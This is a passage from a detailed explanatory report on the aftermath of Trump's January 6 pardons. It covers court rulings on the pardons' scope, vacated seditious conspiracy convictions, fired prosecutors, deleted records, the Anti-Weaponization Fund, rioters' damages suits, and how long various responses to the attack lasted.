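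None of this happened for the January 6 defendants. Nobody examined their cases one by one or asked the injured police officers for their views. These steps are the department's own rules and do not bind a president, so skipping them did not invalidate the pardons.

Trump had earlier suggested that he would be selective. In 2023 he said he was inclined to pardon "many of them" but that a couple had probably got out of control. In December 2024 he still allowed for exceptions if someone had been "radical, crazy". Eight days before the inauguration, JD Vance said that people who had committed violence obviously should not be pardoned. After signing the pardons, Trump told Fox News that going through some 1,500 cases would have been very cumbersome.

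That is a reason for not reviewing each case, but it does not explain why Trump included the people who had attacked police. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam War draft evaders as a group, without individual petitions, and excluded anyone whose offence had involved force or violence. A similar sentence in Trump's proclamation would have excluded the assault cases without anyone reviewing them individually.

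### Why one signature was enough

The Constitution gives the president power to grant "Reprieves and Pardons for Offences against the United States, except in Cases of Impeachment". The Supreme Court held in 1866 that Congress cannot limit this power, and that a president can use it at any time after the offence, even before charges are filed. Judge Neomi Rao of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote, quoting a 1998 Supreme Court decision, that clemency decisions are "rarely, if ever" suitable for courts to review.

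The people who wrote the Constitution argued about this use of the pardon power. Alexander Hamilton wanted one person to hold it partly because a well-timed offer of pardon might restore calm during a rebellion, and a legislature would act too slowly. George Mason, who refused to sign the Constitution, objected that a president could pardon crimes he had himself encouraged. James Madison answered that the House could impeach a president who sheltered his associates. In January 2025 Republicans controlled the House, and the Senate had already acquitted Trump once over the attack.

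Trump could pardon the rioters without anyone else's approval, whereas convicting one of a felony at trial had usually required a grand jury, a prosecutor, a judge and a unanimous jury of twelve. No later president has an accepted way to revoke the pardons.

Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes. Some local prosecutors talked in early 2025 about bringing state charges, but none had done so by April 2026, according to Columbus, and most rioters had committed no crime outside the District of Columbia. He thought Maryland might have grounds to investigate Tarrio, who spent January 6 in a Baltimore hotel, because the state has no time limit for prosecuting felonies.

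### Guns found in the searches

Judges could not review Trump's decision to pardon, but they could decide what the pardons covered. The disputes were about the meaning of the phrase "related to". FBI agents searching rioters' homes had found evidence of other crimes, and The Trace (2025) identified at least eight people who faced gun charges as a result. Their lawyers argued that these charges were related to January 6 because the searches were.

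The Justice Department at first rejected the argument that the pardons could cover gun offences, then accepted it in mid-February 2025. Dan Wilson's case tested the change. He had pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede or injure officers on January 6 and to illegally possessing six guns, which agents had found in his Kentucky home in 2022 along with about 4,800 rounds of ammunition. He was serving concurrent five-year sentences when the prison released him by mistake after the proclamation. On February 6, prosecutors told the court that the pardon did not cover the gun offence and that he should return to prison. On February 25, they told it that the pardon did cover the offence. One of them, Jennifer Blackwell, explained that "our understanding of the intent has evolved over time", Newsday reported.

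Judge Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee, said at a hearing that a pardon has to have a fixed meaning and "can't be 'we know it when we see it'", according to Today Headline's *Trump's Jan. 6 pardon doesn't cover rioter's plot to kill FBI agents*. On March 13 she rejected the department's argument, ruling that it had confused offences discovered during the January 6 investigation with offences that occurred at or near the Capitol.

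Wilson asked to be freed while he appealed. On April 2, in *United States of America v. Dan Edwin Wilson* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one. Nina Pillard, an Obama appointee, and Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, agreed with Friedrich that the pardon covered only offences "tethered" to the date and place of the attack. Wilson had kept the guns in another state more than a year later, and prosecutors did not have to prove anything about them that involved the Capitol. The only connection was the "happenstance" of the search. The judges stressed that they were reviewing only the pardon's scope, not its validity. Because this was a request for release, they decided only that Wilson was unlikely to win his appeal.

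Rao, also a Trump appointee, dissented. She wrote that Trump had told the attorney general to carry out the pardon by issuing certificates, and nothing seemed to stop the attorney general from issuing Wilson a new one that listed the guns. Courts probably could not review a new certificate, so she thought they should at least consider deferring to the department's reading of his existing one. The majority had the better reading of the text, since Wilson's certificate only repeated the proclamation's words. But Rao was right that the executive branch could easily get around the ruling. In November 2025 Trump gave Wilson a second pardon, and the Justice Department's *Executive Grant of Clemency* identifies the gun case by its number. PBS reported that Wilson, who was due to stay in prison until 2028, went home that evening.

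Elias Costianes of Maryland had his gun case dropped without needing a second pardon. Agents had found four guns in his home, along with evidence that he used and sold cocaine, according to WBHM's *Justice Department broadens Jan. 6 pardons to cover gun, drug-related charges*. He and the Justice Department argued that the proclamation covered his gun conviction. Judge James Bredar, an Obama appointee, rejected the argument but let prosecutors drop the case because it was on appeal and therefore not final.

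### The plot against investigators and the pipe bombs

Edward Kelley of Tennessee was one of the first rioters to enter the building. While awaiting trial over the attack, he drew up a list of FBI agents and others to kill, and in November 2024 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to murder federal employees. He claimed that the pardon covered this crime too, but the department opposed him throughout. In March 2025 Judge Thomas Varlan, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled that "years and miles" separated the plot from the riot. Kelley had chosen to gather weapons, train with others and hand out the list. Varlan accepted that the plot might be related to the investigation of January 6, but the pardon did not mention the investigation. Kelley later received a life sentence, CBS News reported.

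Varlan's reasoning also applies to the gun cases, and the department never explained where it drew the line. Friedrich noted that it had sought to dismiss cases involving guns, explosives and classified information while continuing with others over child pornography and Kelley's plot. It refused to extend the pardon to David Daniel, on whose computer police found child pornography in a search related to January 6, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump pardons Jan 6 rioter for a second time*. A gun and a computer file found in the same kind of search have the same relation to the attack. The department probably chose which offences it was willing to forgive and then interpreted the pardon to match.

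The last big dispute over the pardons concerned two pipe bombs planted outside the Republican and Democratic party headquarters on the evening before the attack. Neither exploded. In December 2025 the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr. of Virginia, who has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the bombs were part of the same political controversy as the riot, and that police had found them on January 6.

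Judge Amir Ali, a Biden appointee, rejected this in July 2026 without deciding whether the bombs were "related to" the attack. Law&Crime's *'The pardon does not apply to him'* reported that Ali relied on the word "convicted" in the proclamation. Cole had not been convicted of anything when Trump signed it. The order to drop pending indictments did not help him either, because prosecutors first charged him eleven months later.

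Cole's motion was weak, but Columbus, who had represented the House January 6 committee in court, pointed out that the department had made it look stronger than it was, because it had already told a court that the pardon covered people without convictions. The White House objected that Cole was accused of acting on January 5, yet the pardon reportedly covered Cleveland Meredith, who reached Washington on January 7 and threatened in a text message to shoot Nancy Pelosi.

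| Defendant | Other offence | Justice Department's view of the pardon | Judge's ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Wilson | Illegal guns | Not covered, then covered | Not covered | Second pardon |
| Elias Costianes | Illegal guns | Covered | Not covered | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Edward Kelley | Plot to murder investigators | Not covered | Not covered | Life sentence |
| Brian Cole Jr. | Pipe bombs (alleged) | Not covered | Not covered | Trial set for February 2027 |

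The judges gave the same answer in all four cases, but the defendants' fates followed the administration's wishes.

### What the recipients have done since

For Lawfare, Pompilio searched court records and news reports for the names of clemency recipients. She found that at least 97 of them, about one in 16, had been arrested for, charged with or convicted of crimes unrelated to the riot. Her count starts on January 6, 2021, so it includes people who were arrested, charged or convicted before Trump returned to office, while they were awaiting trial or after they had finished a short sentence.

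The cases range from drunk driving to child molestation. Forty-one people faced charges for violent crimes, 28 cases involved guns, and at least 14 people faced charges of sex crimes or crimes involving child abuse images. These groups overlap, and some of the gun cases came from the same FBI searches that led to the disputes over the pardons' scope.

Only 19 of the cases came after the clemency, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams. That is roughly one for every 80 recipients in the first 16 months. Pompilio linked only five arrests to the release itself, because those men would otherwise have been in custody at the time of the alleged conduct. Three were convicted, including Andrew Paul Johnson, who is serving life for child molestation that began before his pardon and continued after it. A fourth was still facing charges in June 2026. The fifth, Tarrio, was arrested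 for simple assault in March 2025, but prosecutors declined to charge him.

Earlier counts were lower mainly because the researchers had found fewer cases. A New York Times editorial in March 2026 counted 39 people since the attack. CREW's *At least 40 pardoned insurrectionists face other criminal charges* reported that at least 12 of its 40 had allegedly offended after the pardon. Pompilio thinks she has missed some too, because nobody supervises people after a pardon and many county court records are hard to search.

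These counts can't show whether the pardons increased crime, because they have no comparison group. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that about half of federal offenders released in 2010 were arrested again within eight years. That rate is far above one in 16, but the commission had access to national arrest records, and many January 6 defendants had no criminal history. The five cases are better evidence against the pardons than the 97, because officials in an ordinary review would have considered whether each prisoner was dangerous.

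### The case for the pardons

A White House spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, described the recipients as "over-prosecuted and targeted by a weaponized Biden DOJ". The best support for the claim of over-prosecution is the obstruction felony, which prosecutors had used against hundreds of people before the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2024. Some had already served time for it by then. Trump's supporters also repeated the defendants' complaints about Washington juries, pretrial detention and the treatment of the 2020 rioters.

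Some of these complaints were fair, but smaller remedies would have addressed them. Courts were already cancelling obstruction convictions when Trump took office. He could have shortened excessive sentences, as he did for most of the 14, without forgiving the offence. The complaints also give little reason to pardon the defendants who admitted assaulting police officers.

The argument that pardons aid reconciliation has a longer history. George Washington pardoned two men convicted of treason in the Whiskey Rebellion, a 1794 tax revolt, and Hamilton had defended the pardon power for such occasions. But Trump pardoned people who had tried to keep him in power, not people who had taken up arms against his own government, as Washington did. That is closer to what Mason feared, although no court has found that Trump planned the violence.

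Trump could also reasonably answer anyone who called the pardons a betrayal of the voters by saying that he had promised them during the campaign and won. However, he had not specified how many people they would cover.

### The objections

Judges who had heard the cases objected in their dismissal orders. Beryl Howell, an Obama appointee, wrote that no "national injustice" had occurred and that reconciliation could not begin by glorifying "poor losers" who had disrupted Congress. Tanya Chutkan wrote that dismissing a case could not "whitewash the blood, feces, and terror" the mob left behind. Before the pardons, Matthew Graves, who had overseen the prosecutions, told CNN that "a pardon does not wipe away what occurred," according to a report carried by Madison365.

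The Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police union, had endorsed Trump in 2024. The day after the proclamation, it and the International Association of Chiefs of Police said in a joint statement that they were "deeply discouraged" by clemency for people who had killed or assaulted officers. They criticised Biden as well as Trump, because Biden had just let Leonard Peltier, who was convicted of killing two FBI agents, finish his sentence at home.

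Several Republican senators, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, criticised the pardons for people who had attacked police officers. Mitch McConnell said that nobody should excuse violence against police. Lindsey Graham said that Trump had the legal authority to issue the pardons but had made a mistake, because they suggested that beating up an officer was acceptable.

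In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken on the day of the proclamation and the day after, 58 per cent said Trump should not pardon everyone convicted over the attack. A Washington Post–Ipsos poll in February found that more than eight in ten opposed clemency for violent offenders, while only a little over half opposed it for nonviolent offenders. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose chamber would have had to begin any impeachment, said he did not second-guess the president's decision.

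## The erased convictions, the dismissed officials and the claims for compensation

Trump's January 2025 clemency freed the prisoners but did not cancel any jury's verdict. Over the next two years, his administration persuaded the courts to erase the most serious convictions, fired people who had worked on the cases, removed records of the cases from its websites and planned a fund that could have paid the defendants.

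### The request to vacate the convictions

In early 2026, 12 defendants from the Oath Keepers and Proud Boys trials were free but still felons, because Trump had commuted their sentences without pardoning them. They were eight Oath Keepers, including Stewart Rhodes, and the Proud Boys Ethan Nordean, Joseph Biggs, Zachary Rehl and Dominic Pezzola. Trump had pardoned Enrique Tarrio, and a court had already vacated his conviction in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge ends Jan. 6 case against Proud Boys*.

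The convictions still had legal consequences for the 12. Federal law generally bars felons from owning guns and takes veterans' benefits away from anyone convicted of seditious conspiracy. Rhodes, Biggs and Rehl had served in the armed forces.

All 12 had appealed, but after more than two years nobody had filed an opening brief. If the appeals had gone ahead, the Justice Department would have had to defend the verdicts. On April 14, 2026, just before the Oath Keepers' filing deadline, Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, asked the appeals court to vacate the convictions so that her office could dismiss the charges with prejudice. She argued that the government sometimes makes such requests to the Supreme Court, which routinely grants them (Kunzelman and Richer, 2026, *DOJ moves to erase seditious conspiracy convictions of Oath Keepers, Proud Boys*). She wrote that continuing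 the cases was not "in the interests of justice" but did not say why. Days earlier, prosecutors had opposed some of the defendants' requests to file longer briefs.

Three days later Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee and a former member of the January 6 committee, filed a brief against the request. He accused the department of acting "like in-house counsel for the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys" (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *In New Amicus Brief, Ranking Member Raskin Challenges Trump Administration’s Effort*, 2026).

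Raskin argued that nobody was defending the verdicts because prosecutors and defendants now wanted the same result, and he asked the judges to appoint an outside lawyer to do so. KBIA reported that his lawyers cited two occasions when judges had brought in outsiders, after the Justice Department tried to drop its cases against Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, and Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. Both prosecutions still ended, because Trump pardoned Flynn before the judge had decided and the judge in Adams's case dismissed the charges.

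On May 21 the appeals court vacated the convictions without appointing anyone. It wrote only that this was "just under the circumstances", the wording of the statute that lets appeals courts vacate judgments. The verdicts against Rhodes and the Florida leader Kelly Meggs had lasted about three and a half years, and those against the Proud Boys about three.

Juries convicted ten people of seditious conspiracy, and courts have now vacated all ten convictions. The appeals court never ruled on whether the defendants' plans for January 6 amounted to that crime, so future prosecutors will have no appellate ruling on these facts, and the defendants will never know whether their appeals would have succeeded.

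### Why both judges said the law left them no choice

The original charges were still in place. Under a federal rule, prosecutors needed "leave of court" to dismiss them, so two trial judges had to agree.

| | Proud Boys | Oath Keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 4 | 8 |
| Prosecutors ask to vacate convictions | April 14, 2026 | April 14, 2026 |
| Appeals court vacates them | May 21, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
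| Trial judge | Timothy Kelly | Amit Mehta |
| Judge demands fuller reasons | No | Yes, on May 29 |
| Judge dismisses charges with prejudice | July 10, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

The appeals court in Washington has given trial judges conflicting guidance about this rule. In *United States v. Ammidown* (1973), it wrote that when a defendant agrees to a dismissal, the judge should demand a real explanation from prosecutors because the public may need protection. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), it wrote that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely for disagreeing with the prosecutors' decision. Both cases involved other kinds of requests, so lawyers can dispute how far either ruling binds a judge.

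Kelly, a Trump appointee who had sentenced all four Proud Boys, relied mainly on *Fokker*. In his *Memorandum* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he wrote that there was "little mystery" about the government's reasons, since Trump's views on the prosecutions were well known. He added that refusing the request would not revive the convictions, and that a judge cannot force prosecutors to hold a trial.

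Several judges had dismissed other January 6 cases without prejudice in 2025. Kelly dismissed this one with prejudice because a new president could otherwise try to bring it again, even though it was doubtful that a court could punish the men any further. He thought another prosecution would be close to the harassment of defendants that the rule exists to prevent. He added that nobody should mistake his ruling for agreement with the government's decision.

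Mehta, an Obama appointee, thought *Ammidown* still applied and that a two-page request was not enough. Prosecutors answered his order in the Justice Department's *Government’s Supplemental Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026). He rejected their three main reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026):

- Prosecutors said a retrial would harass the defendants, because the commutations ruled out any further punishment. Mehta called this "a strange argument", since the government had no plan to charge them again.
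- Prosecutors said Trump's proclamation required them to drop pending cases. Mehta replied that Trump had deliberately left these convictions standing, and that the cases were pending again only because the department had asked the appeals court to vacate them.
- Prosecutors said two public trials, with over 15,000 pages of transcripts and more than 700 exhibits, had already satisfied the public's interest. Mehta replied that the public has an interest in accountability as well as publicity.

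Prosecutors did not claim that the evidence was weak, that the trials were unfair or that anyone in the department had behaved improperly. They mentioned *Fischer*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that would probably have ended the obstruction convictions, but Mehta noted that it did not justify erasing the other convictions.

He still granted the request. He thought the dismissal was against the public interest but treated that as a difference of opinion, which is not a ground for refusal under *Fokker*. He also had no evidence that the prosecutors had failed to carry out their duties properly. Neither he nor Kelly knew of any appeals court that had upheld a judge's refusal in a case like this.

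Mehta had slightly more discretion than he used. The Supreme Court noted in 1977 that courts had allowed judges to refuse a dismissal "clearly contrary to the public interest", a passage Mehta quoted. But a refusal would have achieved little, for the practical reasons Kelly gave. The appeals court had the better opportunity to refuse in May, when the verdicts still existed. Two months later it upheld Peter Navarro's contempt conviction without the Justice Department's support, but the department had not asked it to vacate that conviction.

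Edward Vallejo's lawyers objected to Mehta's criticism, saying the judge had added "advisory opinions" that were unfair to an innocent man, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy charges against Oath Keepers*. They were right that the presumption of innocence returns when a court vacates a conviction, but the trial evidence, including Vallejo's message that he was standing by with the guns, is still on the record.

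Mehta pointed out another odd result. Joshua James and Brian Ulrich, two Oath Keepers charged in the same case, pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and helped the investigation. The government did not ask the courts to vacate their convictions, so they still have them, unlike the defendants who denied the crime. Many pardoned rioters who pleaded guilty to minor offences also still have their convictions.

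### The fired prosecutors and FBI staff

On January 31, 2025, eleven days after the proclamation, acting deputy attorney general Emil Bove ordered the dismissal of about two dozen prosecutors whom the Washington office had hired for the January 6 cases. Bove, a former defence lawyer for Trump, objected that the previous administration had made their temporary jobs permanent after the election. He also ordered the removal of several senior FBI officials and demanded a list of everyone who had worked on the investigation. The bureau handed over details of more than 5,000 employees.

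More dismissals followed, and several of those fired sued. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by July 2026 Trump's appointees had fired many of the FBI officials and prosecutors who had investigated the attack.

In October 2025 two other prosecutors wrote in a court filing that a "mob" had carried out a "riot" at the Capitol. The filing was for the sentencing of Taylor Taranto, a pardoned rioter whom a judge had since convicted of gun offences. The department put the prosecutors on leave over the passage and replaced the filing with a version that omitted it.

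An administration is entitled to change its priorities and move staff to other work, but these dismissals punished prosecutors for bringing cases they were assigned. Their superiors had approved the cases, and judges appointed by presidents of both parties had allowed them to proceed. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration deepens quest to stamp out the events of Jan. 6* quoted a former prosecutor who would criticise the department only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

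In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi created a "Weaponization Working Group" to look for political abuse in earlier investigations, including the January 6 prosecutions. She said it would distinguish wrongdoing from the good-faith work of employees who had followed orders. Ed Martin, who took charge of the group that May, said it would publicly name people it could not charge. The group was still examining the work of January 6 investigators in April 2026.

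By then some of the people they had investigated were running for office. A man who had pleaded guilty to assaulting police was seeking a House seat in South Carolina, and another pardoned defendant was running for governor of Oregon. A Florida man photographed carrying off Nancy Pelosi's lectern was running for his county commission, with a silhouette of the scene as his logo.

### The deleted records and the official account

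In 2025 the Justice Department took down a searchable database of every charge and conviction from the investigation. In 2026 it admitted that it had also deleted news releases about the cases, including those about Tarrio's arrest and conviction, and called the releases "partisan propaganda".

These deletions made the history harder to find but did not destroy it. The Internet Archive, an independent library of old web pages, has copies of hundreds of the releases, and the courts keep their own files of indictments, exhibits and rulings. Losing the database matters more than losing the releases, because the database let anyone see all the cases in one place. The deletions also weaken the department's argument to Mehta that erasing the verdicts would leave the public record intact.

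On the fifth anniversary of the attack, the White House published its own account, *January 6* (2026), which describes the day as a "peaceful protest turned tragedy" and blames "Deep State entrapment". Calling the protest peaceful conflicts with the injuries to police. The entrapment claim starts from the fact that the FBI had informants in the crowd. But the Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that none of the 26 informants in Washington that day had permission to break the law or encourage others to do so, and that the FBI had no undercover employees there.

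In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring a plaque to be installed at the Capitol within a year to honour the police who had defended it. The plaque was ready, but the House's Republican leaders did not install it. Speaker Mike Johnson's office said the law could not be carried out as written. Harry Dunn and Daniel Hodges, two officers who had fought the crowd, sued over the delay in June 2025. In January 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, the Senate agreed without opposition to display the plaque in its own part of the building.

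### Refunds and the Babbitt settlement

Courts had ordered many rioters to pay restitution for repairs to the Capitol, usually $500 for a misdemeanour and $2,000 for a felony. Whether they can get it back depends on whether their convictions still stand. The Supreme Court held in 1877 that a pardon does not entitle anyone to money already paid into the Treasury. In 2017 it held that the government must return money paid because of a conviction if a court cancels that conviction and no retrial will follow.

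Yvonne St. Cyr of Idaho was still appealing her conviction when Trump pardoned her, and the appeals court vacated it. In August 2025 Judge John Bates ordered the government to refund her $2,270. The same reasoning should also apply to any restitution that the 12 Oath Keepers and Proud Boys paid.

In 2025 the administration agreed to a much larger payment, nearly $5 million, to settle a $30 million lawsuit by the family of Ashli Babbitt, whom a police officer shot as she climbed through a broken door panel near the House chamber. Prosecutors had decided in 2021 not to charge the officer, and the Capitol Police had cleared him. The Justice Department had been preparing to defend him in court before Trump took office, though governments often settle such suits to avoid the risk of a trial, and Babbitt was unarmed. The Capitol Police chief, Thomas Manger, said he was extremely disappointed by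 the settlement.

### The Anti-Weaponization Fund

In May 2026 the administration announced a plan that could have paid far more people. Trump had sued the Internal Revenue Service for $10 billion over the leak of his tax returns, and his own Justice Department settled the suit by creating a $1.776 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who said the government had targeted them for political reasons.

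Under the fund described in *‘This is long overdue’* (Cohen, Lybrand and O’Sullivan, 2026), a five-person commission chosen by Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, would decide claims. "Anybody can apply," Blanche told Congress. Potential claimants included fake electors and people caught up in earlier investigations of Trump, but the largest group was the nearly 1,600 January 6 defendants. One of them, Dominic Box, said he had spent a year and a half in jail awaiting trial and could no longer find work.

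Some defendants had a case for compensation, such as those imprisoned for obstruction before the Supreme Court narrowed that crime. However, the fund was a poor way to assess such claims, because a commission chosen by one official could have paid them without a court testing the evidence. People who say federal officials wronged them can already sue, which puts their evidence before a judge.

On May 20, Dunn and Hodges, the officers in the plaque case, sued to stop any payments. Associated Press' *Officers who defended Capitol from rioters sue to block payouts* (2026) reported that Blanche had refused the day before to rule out paying people who had assaulted police. The legal group Democracy Forward also sued in Virginia on behalf of plaintiffs including a fired prosecutor. By early June the department said it was abandoning the plan, but on June 12 Judge Leonie Brinkema, a Clinton appointee,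 still extended an order blocking the fund, according to Roll Call's *Court extends block on ‘anti-weaponization’ fund* (2026).

Two Republican senators wanted the promise in writing before they would support Blanche's confirmation as attorney general. On August 2 he signed an order ending the fund, and the Senate later confirmed him by a single vote. The senators succeeded because Blanche needed their support, whereas Congress had no similar leverage over Trump when he issued the pardons.

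At the next hearing, on September 18, Brinkema still doubted that the plan was dead, because Trump had kept praising it in public. She said the underlying issues were "still alive and kicking", Boston 25 News reported. She did not rule that day on the government's request to dismiss the suit. A former department lawyer told CBS News that Blanche's order would not stop anyone from reviving the fund.

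Judge Kathleen Williams found that the two sides in the settlement that created the fund had colluded and that Trump's suit was cover for an arrangement with no viable legal basis, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did the DOJ offer $2.5 million to five plaintiffs*. An appeal was pending at the start of December.

The New Republic's *Trump's January 6 Slush Fund Is Still Alive* described a $2.5 million deal for five people and companies, some with ties to Trump's businesses, that were suing over leaked tax records. The department's offer raises similar concerns about favouritism, but nobody has identified the five as January 6 defendants.

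### The rioters' lawsuits

With the fund gone, the defendants turned to the courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people seek damages for wrongs by federal employees. They must first file a claim with the agency they blame, and they can sue if it refuses or does not answer within six months. In ABC News' *'They should be reimbursed'* (2026), the lawyer Peter Ticktin said he planned claims for about 400 clients. He had already sued on behalf of nine people for at least $1 million each.

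By October 2026 at least 199 people had filed suits connected to the January 6 cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump-pardoned January 6 US Capitol rioters file lawsuits seeking taxpayer-funded payouts*. Of these, 53 had pleaded guilty to, or been convicted at trial of, assaulting, resisting or impeding officers. The suits allege that prosecutors coerced guilty pleas or misled courts, and that jails mistreated detainees. Dreid (2026), in *Jan. 6 Rioters Say They Were Unfairly Prosecuted*, reported a suit by ten men that November.

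The Justice Department has strong defences if it chooses to use them. The government is generally immune from suits over prosecutors' decisions to bring charges, and a grand jury indictment is evidence that the prosecutors had good grounds. Claimants must also file within two years. In August 2026 the department used that deadline against a class action by rioters who said the police had used excessive force, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. moves to dismiss Jan. 6 class action lawsuit*. The plaintiffs had known of their injuries since the day of the attack, but the earliest claim dated from July 2025.

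The deadline is less of a problem for people who say prosecutors charged them maliciously, because they usually cannot sue until the criminal case has ended in their favour. That requirement is an obstacle for most pardoned rioters, who still have convictions. The Proud Boys leaders have also sued, and the vacated verdicts may help them. Prosecutors have argued against their suit too, and the leaders' lawyer said in October that there had been no settlement talks.

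The larger concern is that the department could settle weak claims. It has already settled suits by Flynn and by Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, that it had opposed. At least five of the January 6 plaintiffs are former clients of Stanley Woodward, now the department's third-ranking official. Asked whether he was staying out of these cases, the department said only that he "complies with all ethics advice".

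Trump has been inconsistent about paying the defendants. In June he said "they should be reimbursed". He later told NBC News that he would have to look at it but would not be inclined to pay people who had assaulted police. Blanche told senators in July that he knew of no settlement of a January 6 claim. He must have meant the defendants' claims, because the Babbitt settlement was already a year old.

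| Claim or plan | Amount sought or planned | Known result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Babbitt family's lawsuit | $30 million | Nearly $5 million agreed |
| Anti-Weaponization Fund | $1.776 billion | Ended before it paid anyone |
| Defendants' damages suits | At least $1 million each in one suit | No known settlement as of July |
| St. Cyr's restitution | $2,270 | Judge ordered a refund |

Any settlement would come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent pool of public money available without a new vote in Congress. The Treasury lists the fund's payments in a public database, but a lawsuit accuses officials of leaving out required details. Agencies also review the initial claims in private, and CREW (2026) sued in September for records of those claims.

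### Why a later president could not easily prosecute again

A president who took office in January 2029 and wanted to restart the prosecutions would face a different obstacle for each group of defendants.

The pardons of more than a thousand people are final. Trump has argued against Biden's pardons on the grounds that a machine signed them, but a later president could not use that argument against Trump's, because he signed his proclamation by hand in front of cameras.

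The 12 Oath Keepers and Proud Boys have not been pardoned for these convictions, but the judges dismissed their charges with prejudice, which bars prosecutors from bringing them again. Even a dismissal without prejudice would probably have left a later president little chance to revive the cases. Once the usual five-year limit on federal charges has passed, prosecutors normally have six months after a dismissal to bring a new indictment, and for these defendants that period would have ended in early 2027.

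The five-year limit has also passed for most of the charges against the roughly 300 people whose cases were pending when Trump returned to office. The limit for destroying government property is eight years, so it expires in early January 2029, about two weeks before the next president takes office.

Other parts of the reversal would be easier to undo. A new attorney general could restore the deleted database and offer the fired prosecutors their jobs back, though many will have built careers elsewhere. Recovering settlement money would be harder, because a valid settlement binds the government even after the president who approved it leaves office.

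## Which responses lasted, and why

By the end of November 2026, Trump, the Justice Department and the courts had undone most of the punishments for the attack, but the laws that Congress passed in response were still in force. The table shows how long the main responses lasted, to the nearest month, counting up to the end of November 2026 for those still in force.

| Response | Imposed | Undone | Duration | Who could undo it |
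|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ban on Trump | January 8, 2021 | November 19, 2022 | 1 year 10 months | The company's owner |
| Facebook and Instagram's ban | January 7, 2021 | February 9, 2023 | 2 years 1 month | The company |
| YouTube's ban | January 12, 2021 | March 17, 2023 | 2 years 2 months | The company |
| Corporate pledges on donations | January 2021 | Mostly by November 2022 | Under 2 years | Each company |
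| Tarrio's 22-year sentence | September 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 1 year 4 months | The president |
| Seditious conspiracy verdicts against Rhodes and Meggs | November 2022 | May 21, 2026 | 3 years 6 months | An appeals court, at the Justice Department's request |
| Navarro's contempt conviction | September 2023 | Still in force | 3 years 3 months | The courts |
| Federal charges against Trump | August 1, 2023 | November 25, 2024 | 1 year 4 months | The Justice Department, with the judge's leave |
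| Colorado's order keeping Trump off the ballot (on hold during the appeal) | December 19, 2023 | March 4, 2024 | 76 days | U.S. Supreme Court |
| Michigan fake elector charges | July 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years 2 months | A state judge |
| Georgia charges | August 2023 | November 26, 2025 | 2 years 3 months | The state prosecutor |
| Wisconsin forgery charges | June 2024 | Still pending | 2 years 6 months | The state prosecutor or a judge |
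| Giuliani's loss of his New York licence | June 2021 | Still in force | 5 years 5 months | New York's courts |
| Griffin's ban from office | September 2022 | Still in force | 4 years 3 months | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress |
| House committee's published report | December 22, 2022 | Still public | 3 years 11 months | Nobody |
| Capitol Police Emergency Assistance Act | December 2021 | Still in force | 4 years 11 months | Both chambers and the president |
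| Electoral Count Reform Act | December 29, 2022 | Still in force | 3 years 11 months | Both chambers and the president |

The durations of the surviving measures are minimums, and the Electoral Count Reform Act has so far outlasted the verdicts against Rhodes and Meggs by only five months. The cases are also not independent, since Trump's 2024 victory ended several of the responses. Seventeen connected cases can't establish a general rule, but they can show where an explanation fails.

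### How many people had to agree

Measures that one person or company could lift alone mostly ended within about two years. Repealing either of the two statutes takes a majority of the House, usually 60 senators, and the president's approval, and nobody has come close to getting that support. Griffin's ban is even harder to lift and also remains in force.

The seditious conspiracy verdicts are the main exception. Undoing them took the Justice Department, an appeals court and two trial judges, but this requirement gave the verdicts little protection. Once the department had changed its mind, the courts deferred to it. No lawyer defended the verdicts before the appeals court, and both trial judges thought the law left them almost no room to refuse.

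The number of people who must agree to end a measure also does not predict when it will end. Any president could have freed the rioters without anyone else's agreement, but they stayed in prison while Biden was president. Trump ended their sentences on a single evening, when Dempsey had served five months of his and others had served years.

### Who won office

The 2024 election explains the timing of the federal reversals better than any feature of the punishments does. The winner, Donald Trump, was the candidate the attackers had supported and had been a defendant himself.

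It cannot explain why the companies let Trump back on their platforms in 2022 and 2023, when he held no office. It does not explain *Fischer* either, because the Supreme Court narrowed the obstruction charge while Biden's Justice Department was defending it. In Michigan and Nevada, judges threw out cases brought by Democratic attorneys general who were still in office. Some prosecutions were weak and would probably have failed whoever had won in 2024.

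Winning office also helped only where the office had power over the penalty or prosecution. Trump has been president for almost two years, but he cannot restore Giuliani's law licence or end the Wisconsin prosecution. In Arizona the relevant election was for attorney general, in which Kris Mayes beat an opponent who had promised to end her case.

### Punishing people and changing rules

New rules have lasted better than punishments, partly because people who are punished have a strong motive to fight the punishment. Almost 1,600 defendants had lawyers, families and supporters who wanted the prosecutions reversed. The law on counting electoral votes hasn't yet harmed anyone, and Trump had little reason to resent it when the 2025 count under its rules confirmed his election.

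But the longest-lasting response in the table is a punishment, Giuliani's loss of his law licence. Disbarments can be challenged, and Eastman has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn his, according to Al Bayan's *شبح السادس من يناير يطارد ترامب حتى نهاية ولايته*, an Emirati newspaper's summary of a Politico report. Even so, courts that answer to neither the president nor Congress have kept these penalties in place.

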